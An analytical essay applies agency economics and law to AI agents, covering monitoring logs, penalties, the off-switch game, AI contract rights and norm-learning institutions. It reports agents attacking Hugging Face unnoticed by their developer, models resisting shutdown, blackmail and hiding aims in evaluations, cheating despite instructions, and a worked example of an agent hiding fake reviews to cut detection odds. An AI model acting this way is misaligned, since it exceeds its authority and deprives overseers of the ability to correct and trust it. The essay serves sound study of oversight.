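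How the principal assigns monitors matters too. Baldenius, Melumad and Ziv, in *Monitoring in Multiagent Organizations*, find that if a monitor's errors tend to go in the same direction, the firm should have that monitor check several agents so that it can compare them. If a harsh reviewer checks one shop agent and a lenient reviewer checks another, the first agent will look worse than it is. If both reviewers check both agents, the harshness affects each agent equally and doesn't distort the comparison. But comparing agents will not reveal a fault that the reviewers overlook in all of them.

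Kolt also worries that AI monitoring will encourage people to trust AI agents with more. An owner who used to approve every payment might stop doing so once a monitor was in place. If the monitor then failed, the agent would be handling far more money than she would have allowed it without one.

### What a log does not show

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than any employee. Software can store every command, message and payment, whereas few managers would agree to be filmed all day. A good log exposes much that would otherwise be hidden action, such as the cheating that Thaman found behind some correct answers.

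Someone still has to read the log. If a shop agent handles 1,000 orders a day and takes 50 steps on each, a person who spends five seconds on every step will need 69 hours to read one day's records. An AI monitor can read them faster, but it has the weaknesses already described.

Other information is missing from the log, however carefully anyone reads it. A log shows which supplier the agent bought from, but not whether another would have been better or which suppliers the agent never considered. This is hidden information in Arrow's sense. The log also records the exact words of a message to a customer, but not whether they misled him. It normally covers only the systems the principal controls, so if a courier company's agent arranges the deliveries, the courier company has those records. Kolt's proposals for identifiers and shared records address this problem. Models' written reasoning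 has become a less dependable guide to what they are doing and why, so it is less useful for explaining what the record of actions leaves out.

An action can also stay hidden for a time from the party best placed to see it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI was both the agents' developer and their principal, yet according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR's independent investigation, also published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators could reconstruct all this afterwards, so a lack of records does not explain OpenAI's delay.

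Kolt observes that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. A record read a week later can help a developer repair the agent or help a victim prove a claim, but it cannot make a leaked customer list secret again. To prevent such harm, the principal has to step in before the action takes effect, for instance by holding every export of customer data until a person approves it. The number of actions she can usefully hold depends on how many that person can properly consider in a day.

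## Sanctions: dismissal, penalties and giving AI agents something to lose

A record of misconduct helps a principal partly because she can use it against the agent. A manager who cheats risks his job, savings and reputation, and if he values them enough, he will behave well even when nobody is looking. How much he needs to have at risk depends on how often cheats get caught.

### When a penalty deters

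Let g be what an agent gains by cheating, p the chance that someone catches him, and F the penalty. If he does not mind risk and keeps the gain either way, he will stay honest when

p × F ≥ g

If an agent gains $10 by cheating and the penalty is $100, catching one cheat in ten is enough to deter him. But a $5 penalty won't deter him at any rate of detection, because he comes out $5 ahead even if the principal catches him every time.

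A fine works only if the agent can pay it, so rare checks with very large fines can fail even if the formula seems to justify them. A court can order a man who owns $5 to pay $100, but it can collect only $5. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Being unable to pay also makes agents careless. Suppose a courier can spend $2 on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $100 accident from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution prevents $5 of harm on average, so a courier who could pay the full damages will take it. A courier with only $30 to lose saves himself $1.50 on average, which is less than the precaution costs, so he won't take it.

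A dismissed agent loses only the difference in value between his job and the next best one. The tenant farmer who earned $10 in agency rent would lose that $10 every season if the landlord replaced him, while a worker on the going wage could easily find a similar job. The rents that make delegation expensive therefore also make dismissal a penalty.

### What each sanction presupposes

Kolt divides enforcement into termination, legal penalties and informal sanctions. Each takes something away from the agent, so each depends on the agent having that thing and wanting to keep it.

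At common law, a principal can terminate the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. The authority can also end if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer consent. For example, a shop's buyer who hears that its warehouse has burned down should stop ordering stock. Kolt sees two obstacles to terminating AI agents. Stopping one may cause heavy losses where a lot depends on it, and a capable one might resist. Even when termination is easy, it may not work as a punishment. A manager who is dismissed loses his salary, but an AI agent loses nothing that it is known to value, and other copies of it keep working in other shops.

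Legal penalties include fines, the loss of a licence and imprisonment. Kolt finds it unclear how these could deter AI agents, which do not by default value money or personal freedom. He cites Lawrence Solum's observation that corporations raise a similar difficulty. A corporation cannot go to prison, but a fine costs its shareholders money and may cost its managers their jobs, and the managers can change how it behaves. A fine for an AI agent's conduct could work the same way if the developer or user had to pay it. According to a review of Kolt's article on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, someone other than the AI agent will have to pay for the harm.

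Informal sanctions, such as a bad reputation, work on people who care what others think of them or depend on others for business. They also work only if others can recognise the offender, which is difficult if the same AI agent can return under another name. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites, argue that the companies that make AI systems may be very sensitive to their own reputations and could perhaps train their agents to take those reputations into account.

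Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, also cited by Kolt, argue that a penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm counts the penalty as a cost. Suppose a developer builds a shop agent that subtracts the expected fine from the profit of every plan. Fake reviews would bring in $10, the fine is $200, and the platform catches 10 per cent of offenders. The expected fine is $20, so the agent rejects the plan. If it can cut the chance of detection to 4 per cent by spreading the reviews over many accounts, the expected fine falls to $8 and the plan becomes worthwhile. An agent that counts the penalty as a cost therefore has a reason to hide misconduct as well as to avoid it. Human offenders face the same temptation, but many also have scruples that do not depend on the chance of being caught.

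### Correction without deterrence

Dismissing a dishonest cashier deters other cashiers only if they fear for their jobs, but it keeps the dishonest one away from the till either way. Similarly, a developer can withdraw an AI model, retrain it or restrict its tools whether or not the model has anything to lose. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from a model that tended to exceed its authority, even if the model was indifferent to the decision.

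Retraining can also do more than a reprimand, because it changes the agent's dispositions directly. An employer who fines a careless worker has to hope that he will take more care, but a developer can test the retrained model on the same cases to see whether the fault has gone.

A developer can correct only the faults it has found, and by then they may have harmed some customers. The threat of dismissal, by contrast, can prevent misconduct that the employer has never seen. Customers can switch to a rival product, but it may run on the same model and have the same fault. A strongly strategic system would also have reason to prevent people from correcting it.

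### The off-switch game

An AI agent can resist shutdown without fearing death. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so the goal alone gives it a reason to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a design that would remove this reason.

Their game has one robot and one human. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise her utility but is uncertain what that utility is. She cannot write down her whole utility function, though she can tell whether a particular plan is good for her.

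Suppose a shop agent is considering a half-price sale. It thinks the sale is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4, because she may not want to annoy customers who have just paid full price.

| Agent's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Hold the sale at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the sale and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

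Waiting is worth 4.8 more than acting, which is the average loss the owner prevents by stopping a bad sale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly.

The result depends on her decision carrying information. If lightning struck the switch 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and the agent would do better to hold the sale at once.

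As the robot becomes more certain, it has less incentive to wait, and fewer human mistakes are enough to remove that incentive. In the next table, the possible values are still +10 and −12, and the last column assumes that the owner is equally likely to misjudge a good sale and a bad one.

| Agent's probability that the sale is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
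|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20 | 6.00 | 44% |
| 90% | 7.80 | 9.00 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.90 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is right will therefore bypass an owner who makes two mistakes in a hundred. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the agent's own estimate of its reliability, so an overconfident agent will bypass its owner even when this isn't justified.

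The paper's own model of human error is more forgiving, because it makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the plan, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the plan's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions closely follow the plan's value. The second is the average loss from being overruled if she did it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the bell curve and this pattern of error typically unrealistic. It finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, five statistics determine the robot's choice.

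A designer cannot solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything, because the robot could not then tell which plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A shop agent chooses among thousands of products and prices. If it referred every doubtful choice to the owner, the extra work would probably cause her to make more mistakes. The game implies that a confident agent would have less reason to ask an owner who makes more mistakes.

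The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn her wishes from those sources, and then decide for itself.

The robot accepts shutdown because it shares the owner's goal and she knows something it doesn't, not because of any punishment. Suppose the shop agent also lost c points of its own whenever she switched it off. Waiting would then be worth 6 − 0.4c to the agent, and if c exceeded 12, it would do better to bypass her. An owner who made dismissal painful enough to deter misconduct would also give the agent a reason to prevent its own dismissal. Kolt has the same worry about designing AI agents to value their freedom.

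A strongly strategic system that pursues the wrong goal has no reason to treat the human's decision as useful information, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that its designers might have to compensate it for accepting correction. Suppose its present reward function gives it an expected 20 points if it carries on and 5 if it is corrected. It needs at least 15 points in compensation. If the designers offer 18, it gains by provoking the correction. An offer of exactly 15 leaves it indifferent, which resembles an approach by Nate Soares and colleagues that adjusts an agent's utility function so that it will allow shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieves is a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

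### How current models respond to shutdown

Developers do not build language models to play this game, so only experiments can show how the models respond to shutdown. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites studies from late 2024 in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves when doing so served the goal they had in the test. Some also hid their aims during safety evaluations. Rauba and colleagues cite blackmail simulations with similar results.

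Critics object that such scenarios often give a model a goal and then make shutdown the main obstacle to it. A model that interferes with the shutdown may be trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than to survive. It may also have recognised that the situation is artificial. The objection about instructions is plausible, since clearer wording greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outsiders in AISI's simulation. But it affects how to fix the problem more than how dangerous the problem is. Like the coffee robot, a model that disables a switch only to finish its task is just as hard to stop as one that wants to survive. These experiments show that models can behave in this way, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

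Salib and Goldstein consider today's AI systems too weak to escape human control, and note that people can turn off GPT-4 instantly. Being able to turn a system off helps only if its owner knows something is wrong, and OpenAI did not know during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to give future AI systems something to lose. They mean systems of roughly human ability that can reason strategically and whose goals differ somewhat from people's. They think the law could not control such systems by threatening penalties, because the systems would already expect to be shut down or retrained. For example, a company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. They compare such a system to a criminal who already faces the death penalty,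 whom no further punishment can deter.

In this model, the conflict is a game between AI systems and humans. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Human attacks include shutting down or retraining an AI system. The table lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
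| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. In their example, such a right leads humans to exploit obedient AI systems instead of destroying them, which gives the systems a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The systems obey because rebellion would bring them only 1,000, and humans prefer exploitation because leaving the systems alone would bring them only 3,000. However, the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give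 up more than 1,000 to secure obedience, which would leave them with less than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw a right that lowers their payoff, especially if they expected the systems to grow stronger.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Suppose an AI system offers to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. Without a court, a side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing in return gets 5, so neither trusts the other and each ends up with 1. If a court awards damages for breach, cheating yields only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

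A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary trades are small enough for courts to handle, and the parties can repeat them. One trade gives each side a payoff of 3, but 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than a successful attack would.

AI systems would need other rights to make their contracts worth having. If they had no property rights, an owner could confiscate whatever they earned. If they couldn't sue for deliberate harm, a person could threaten to destroy a system unless it accepted his terms. Corporations already have all these rights. Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and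 Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The game supports their proposal less strongly than they suggest. They leave out discounting, the preference for having something now over having it later, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each side values the next trade at a fraction δ of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Two sides that trade every day can discount the future by almost 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade, but the limit falls to about 0.7 per cent a year if they trade once a month.

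Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Each side should therefore trade only if it is sure enough that the other will too. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, it needs to be 99.9 per cent sure, compared with 50 per cent at 6,000 and about 17 per cent at 10,000. Contract rights would make peace possible where the original game ruled it out, but the two sides would still need to trust each other, especially at the beginning.

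People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have a comparative advantage in some work even after AI systems surpass them at everything. An AI system might pay a person to do a job it could do better itself, because it could earn far more doing other work.

Property would also make ordinary penalties possible. If the authorities catch one cheat in ten, deterring a $10 fraud takes a $100 fine, which a system with $100 in its account could pay. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems need these rights before the law can impose enforceable duties on them directly.

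### Paying for disclosure

Some AI safety researchers have proposed more limited deals, in which a developer pays an AI system to reveal that its goals differ from what the developer intended, or to cooperate with oversight. The payment might be computing time or a donation to a cause the system chooses. Suppose a system has a hidden plan with a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 100 to it, so the plan is worth 10 on average. An offer of 20 should persuade the system to confess if it thinks the developer is more than 50 per cent likely to pay.

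An AI agent currently has little reason to expect people to keep their promises to it. As Salib and Goldstein point out, the law lets people break promises to AI systems without penalty and lets owners take whatever the systems earn. A developer could build a reputation by keeping small promises, but only with systems that had reliable information about the developer's record.

Payment might also attract false confessions. A system with no hidden plan loses nothing by claiming to have one, so it will confess too if it values the payment at all. The developer would have to limit payment to claims it could check, such as the location of a flaw the system had hidden in code, rather than vague admissions of bad intentions, which would be much less useful.

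### Whether this recreates the agency problem

One objection to giving AI agents property, which Kolt takes from Oliver, is that an agent with its own resources has a conflict of interest. Suppose a supplier offers a shop's agent $50 to buy overpriced stock. An agent with no use for money has no reason to accept. Giving it an account that it wants to fill creates a reason, and if the owner would discover one bribe in five, she needs a penalty of at least $250 to deter the agent from accepting.

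Salib and Goldstein do not address Oliver, but a reply follows from their argument. They assume that the system already has goals its developer did not intend, so the conflict exists before anyone grants it rights. A contract reduces that conflict by giving each side a reason to help the other. A system that wants computing time can earn it by designing a vaccine, and has less need to steal it.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether an agent already has stable interests, and its developer may not be able to tell. If people withhold rights from a system that turns out to have interests, they can grant them later, provided that the conflict has not already begun. Withdrawing rights that were granted too early is harder, because the proposal works only if AI systems believe that the rights will last.

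Even where the reply succeeds, it changes the relationship. An agent must put the principal's interests before his own, but a party to an ordinary contract may look after himself. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, the user who wants $1 million from a retail platform would be dealing with something closer to an independent contractor. She could sue it for breach and it could pay, but it would owe her only what the contract required. Her contract would probably have many of the same gaps as her original instruction. A right to sue for destruction might also restrict shutdown and retraining, which can correct an agent that has nothing to lose. As long as developers can use those methods reliably, they have little reason to give them up for the power to fine their agents.

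## Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's case for external normative structure

Contracts between people have gaps too, yet people hire builders, cleaners and shop managers every day, and most of these arrangements work. In the last part of *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why and draw a lesson for AI. They point out that a contract relies on many things the parties did not create, such as a shared language, customs, courts, and neighbours who refuse to deal with a cheat. They call this support external normative structure.

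1. Contracts are routinely, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete.
2. Human contracts work anyway, because institutions outside the contract supply the missing terms and penalise people who break them.
3. Reward functions are incomplete in the same way.
4. Any robust solution to the alignment problem will therefore also need normative resources from outside the reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present their conclusion as a conjecture, but at the end of the paper they write more firmly that aligning robots with people will "inevitably" require tools of this kind. Their argument supports only the weaker wording. *Learning from Learning Machines*, a 2020 commentary, treats the argument as an analogy between contracts and rewards. An analogy can make it plausible that rewards need to be supplemented by something outside them, but an AI agent might fill the gaps in its reward in a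 way people cannot.

### The worker, the robot and the vase

In contract law, implied terms are obligations that law or custom reads into a contract even though the parties never wrote them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate them with an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When its owner puts it to work, a vase stands in its usual path. The reward depends only on the boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over.

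Suppose the owner hires a human worker on the same terms, paying her per box and not mentioning vases. She walks around the vase because her contract includes an implied term that penalizes breaking it. The owner might deduct the price from her pay or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel guilty or incompetent. Both parties know this when they make the agreement, so the owner does not need to list every breakable object. Implied terms also protect the worker, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if the owner locked her out.

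Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give three variants in which a simple rule against breaking vases fails. The worker may have a deadline that she cannot meet without knocking the vase over. The boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Telling the robot to disturb its surroundings as little as possible does not settle these cases either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into an AI system as impossible as writing a complete contract. The worker does not need the norms written out because she can work out what the people around her would condemn.

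External norms add most where the principal's wishes conflict with other people's claims. The ordinary vase case has a simpler explanation, since a human agent can tell that the owner wouldn't want his vase broken, and for that she has to understand only him, not a community. The sacred vase is a better example because people besides her principal would object to breaking it. Similarly, the owner of an online shop may be glad of fake reviews, and an agent that had learned the owner's wishes perfectly would post them, but the customers they mislead never agreed to this.

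### Predicting condemnation and giving it weight

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system should be able to predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful in its context, and should treat predicted condemnation as a reason against the action. People do this partly because others penalise them, which seems hard to transfer to AI, and partly because they feel guilt and shame. Adam Smith described this second process as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". The counterpart of guilt and shame in an AI system would be a loss that applies whenever the system predicts condemnation.

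Suppose the robot earns one point per box and can move 20 boxes in an hour by going straight through the vase, or 18 by going around it. Its designer subtracts 10 points multiplied by the probability that the community would condemn breaking the vase. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody would condemn the detour.

| Situation | Probability of condemnation | Score for going straight through | Choice (the detour scores 18) |
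|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vase | 95% | 10.5 | Around |
| Deadline of one hour for 20 boxes | 50% | 15.0 | Around |
| Urgent medical supplies | 5% | 19.5 | Straight through |
| Urgent supplies and a sacred vase | 90% | 11.0 | Around |

The reward function has no term for vases or patients, and only the prediction changes from row to row. But the size of the penalty also matters. If it were 2 points, the robot would break the ordinary vase, scoring 18.1 instead of 18. If it were 50, the robot would take the detour while the trauma patients waited. The designer still has to choose this number and can get it wrong, so there is still a gap between the reward function and what the designer wants. The gap is smaller than before because the designer has to set a scale of seriousness instead of listing everything breakable, and people show how serious they consider an offence by how strongly they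 react.

The agent's loss should depend on what people would think of the action, not on the chance that they find out. In the earlier example, the shop agent lowered its expected fine by spreading fake reviews over many accounts, but customers who learned of the reviews would condemn them just as much. An agent whose loss depends on that judgement therefore gains nothing by hiding the reviews.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms, so people must remain responsible for normative judgement. The robot example shows why one might worry about this. If going straight through let the robot move 30 boxes, it would break the ordinary vase for a score of 20.5, whereas a person who considered breaking the vase forbidden would not count the boxes at all.

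The objection is stronger for fraud than for ordinary contract terms. A party who breaks a contract term usually owes only damages, but nobody wants an agent that will commit fraud if the profit is large enough. A designer could rule out fraud completely instead of attaching a penalty to it, though the agent would still have to recognise new kinds of fraud.

### Why norms are not preferences

Much alignment research tries to learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard learning norms as a separate research programme. A preference is one person's comparison of two options, while a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves. Every driver prefers not to crash, but a visitor can't infer from this which side of the road to use, because drivers with that same preference keep left in Britain and right in France.

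Private preferences can even mislead an agent about what a community will accept. Suppose all ten shopkeepers in a street would like to open on Sundays, but each expects the others to shun anyone who does, so they all stay closed. An AI agent that asked each of them privately would conclude that it should open its owner's shop, and she would lose her neighbours' goodwill.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that preferences often result from norms. The worker may prefer the detour because she has already considered how people would react to a broken vase. An economist could answer that norms still come from individuals, through their preferences and their beliefs about one another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield largely accept this, and they expect a full account of norms to build on what individuals perceive and value. But they still claim that preferences alone do not determine the norm, and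 the driving example supports this.

They call a set of such rules, together with effective enforcement, a normative social order. The theory comes from earlier work by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains its two parts. A classification institution labels conduct as punishable or not. In a small band of foragers, this institution may be just group discussion, while a large society needs courts and legislatures. Ordinary members then punish the conduct labelled punishable, for instance by criticising the offender or refusing to trade with him.

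The theory focuses on how people come to punish the same conduct, because if they do, others will avoid that conduct out of self-interest. Even state law depends on this shared punishment. A court order achieves little if the police ignore it and businesses go on dealing with the person who defied it. People will only coordinate on an institution whose rulings they can predict, so those rulings need to be clear, general, neutral and fairly stable.

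### What language models know about norms

Language models learn norms from the same text that shows them what people want. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for every scenario, then compared each model's average error with each person's distance from the group.

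| Model | Average error in points | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own. Someone who knows that most people disapprove of chewing gum in class, but doesn't mind it herself, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly express a person's estimate of a shared standard. Even if they are only partly right, the models' errors are small. GPT-5's estimates accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings.

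The models also shared some mistakes. People rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 was further off. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models interpreted the phrase as reading a private book. The study covered only American norms, and rating an action as inappropriate is not the same as predicting what anyone will do about it.

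An agent that joins a new workplace or marketplace has to learn rules that may not be written down. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-authored, tested this kind of learning with arbitrary norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer, built on the small model Gemma-3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. It could improve its answers by debating with two other agents, but if its message broke their norm, which it had not been told, they replied only "No response".

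A newcomer with a record of its last ten debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when Wynn and colleagues used a frontier Claude Sonnet model. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Results improved when they added a separate component, called a normative module, to infer the norm and edit the newcomer's messages. They tried several designs, and success varied widely with the kind of norm and the model that ran the module.

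Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents harmless quirks that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real norm, the more quirks it copied. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module also treated a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish" as required in every message. Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it takes no effort, so the researchers made it harder by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying takes more effort, but the modules did not become more selective. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

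The test is harsher than most real settings, where a newcomer can ask what it did wrong, and the word limit may have caused some of the fall. But people often enforce norms by silence. If suppliers stopped answering a shop agent's emails, the agent would have to work out whether it had paid late, haggled too hard or used the wrong form of address. The two studies suggest that models generally know familiar norms well but are poor at discovering local ones from people's reactions.

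### Knowing a norm and following it

Even perfect prediction would not give an agent the second ability. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had classed as out of scope, and GPT-5 cheated despite strict instructions. Each model had the relevant information but did not give it enough weight. Better prediction could make such an agent more dangerous, because the agent would know which offences people tend to overlook.

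Hadfield and colleagues separate the two abilities more clearly than the 2018 paper did. Normative competence is the ability to pursue goals in a community while anticipating and avoiding its sanctions. Normative compliance is following the community's classifications even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. They measure competence by how close an agent's results come to those of an agent that already knew the local rules. Fully matching those results may be impossible, because an agent can sometimes discover a rule only by breaking it.

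They measure compliance by sanction regret, which is roughly how many more punishable acts an agent commits than one that follows the community's established pattern, with later acts counting for less. If a shop agent posts 40 fake reviews in a month and a compliant agent would post none, its regret before discounting is 40, even if no customer notices. A monitor can calculate this only for acts it can see and classify, so the measure defines the goal but doesn't solve the problem of hidden action.

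When an agent has no motive to follow norms, an outside system can enforce them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two decades of work on electronic institutions, which are software environments that set roles and rules for the agents in them. A system called AMELI relays messages between the agents and sanctions violations. According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), it does this regardless of how the agents work internally. A retail platform could similarly refuse to publish a review unless the account had bought the product, whether or not the agent cared about honesty. But somebody has to write these rules in advance, so they also have gaps, and they cover only what passes through the platform.

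### Whose norms, and which cases

An online shop may have an owner in one country, suppliers in another and customers in 50 more. Hadfield and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that selects suppliers for a retailer and receives emails in which a supplier's salesperson disparages a racial group. One community might want the agent to drop the supplier, another might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business, and a third might object to personal attacks of any kind. Even if the agent could predict each community's norms perfectly, it would still not know which community's verdict should count.

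Human societies deal with this partly through jurisdiction. A religious group may shun members for immodest dress, but federal law bars it from abusing children. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise let a trade association set standards for those who choose to join, while a city or state imposed others by law. That works where jurisdictions are clear, but on the internet they often are not.

Unjust norms are a more serious difficulty. The 2018 paper calls for AI that can predict the responses of human normative structure "whatever its content", and Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule. In a town where customers boycott any shop that serves members of a minority, an agent with both abilities would learn to turn minority customers away. Hadfield and colleagues mention that American businesses once had no duty to serve customers of all races.

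Their later work offers some protection. They want institutions that respect the equal worth of all and answer to the people they govern, and Smith's impartial spectator judges what deserves blame rather than what attracts it. They also want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. All of these add a moral standard that the ability to predict sanctions does not provide.

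Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to trade with people who ignore court orders. If agents replaced human trading partners without doing this, cheats would have less to fear. But people enforce norms unevenly, and a shopkeeper who quietly serves a boycotted customer may help a bad norm die out. If thousands of copies of one agent all kept to the boycott, they would not weaken the norm in this way.

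Sometimes no existing norm covers a case, or people made the norm for something else. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) observes that websites still restrict AI agents under rules meant for earlier kinds of bot. If a platform bans automated access, it is unclear whether the ban should cover an agent that a registered seller has authorised to manage her listings. The paper proposes that users should ordinarily be free to act through such agents, that agents should disclose whom they represent and for what purpose, and that platforms should justify restrictions by pointing to harm. Because these norms would be new, an agent cannot discover them by predicting what people already condemn.

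### Institutions that AI agents could consult

When people cannot tell what a norm requires, they can ask a lawyer or go to court. The 2018 paper left open whether AI systems would need similar institutions of their own. Hadfield later argued that they will. Hadfield and Koh note that people in long-term business relationships use shared norms to fill gaps in their agreements, and ask how to build AI agents that can do the same. Such relationships usually involve payments too, so agents trained on narrow goals might need money or a system of records to sustain them. Hadfield and Koh add that existing market institutions were made by and for people. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) extends the argument to legal mechanisms such as registers of AI agents.

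Hadfield and colleagues propose Model Specification Institutions. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document setting out acceptable conduct and judge example cases that developers could use to train their models. An agent that met an unclear case could also ask for a ruling while it worked. Suppose a supplier has won a small-claims judgment against a retailer and wants to be paid before delivering the next order. The retailer's agent could ask whether the judgment is valid and whether the community would consider it wrong to delay payment.

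Juries would face too many questions. If 100,000 shop agents each met ten unclear cases a day, they would send a million questions a day. A jury that spent ten minutes on each could answer 48 in an eight-hour day, so the system would need more than 20,000 juries. Hadfield and colleagues therefore allow a model to predict what a jury would say, with regular checks against real verdicts. Most rulings would then come from a model very like a reward model, and an agent could learn to exploit its errors.

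Stańczak and colleagues likewise want developers to borrow from the social, economic and contractual arrangements that align people with one another. They suggest treating gaps in an AI system's objectives as an opportunity for people to help decide how AI systems should behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes Model Specification Institutions in its research agenda, but says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes experiments that would place matched populations of AI agents under different institutional rules. Their results would be better evidence for the conjecture than the analogy with contracts, because they could show whether the same agents behave better with an institution than without one.

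### Law and constitutions inside the model

Some researchers would rather build the norms into the agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve their principals. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law has always assumed that agents have their own duty to obey the law, so that principals cannot profit by having an agent harm other people. A law-following agent working for a shop would refuse to post illegal fake reviews even if the owner wanted them.

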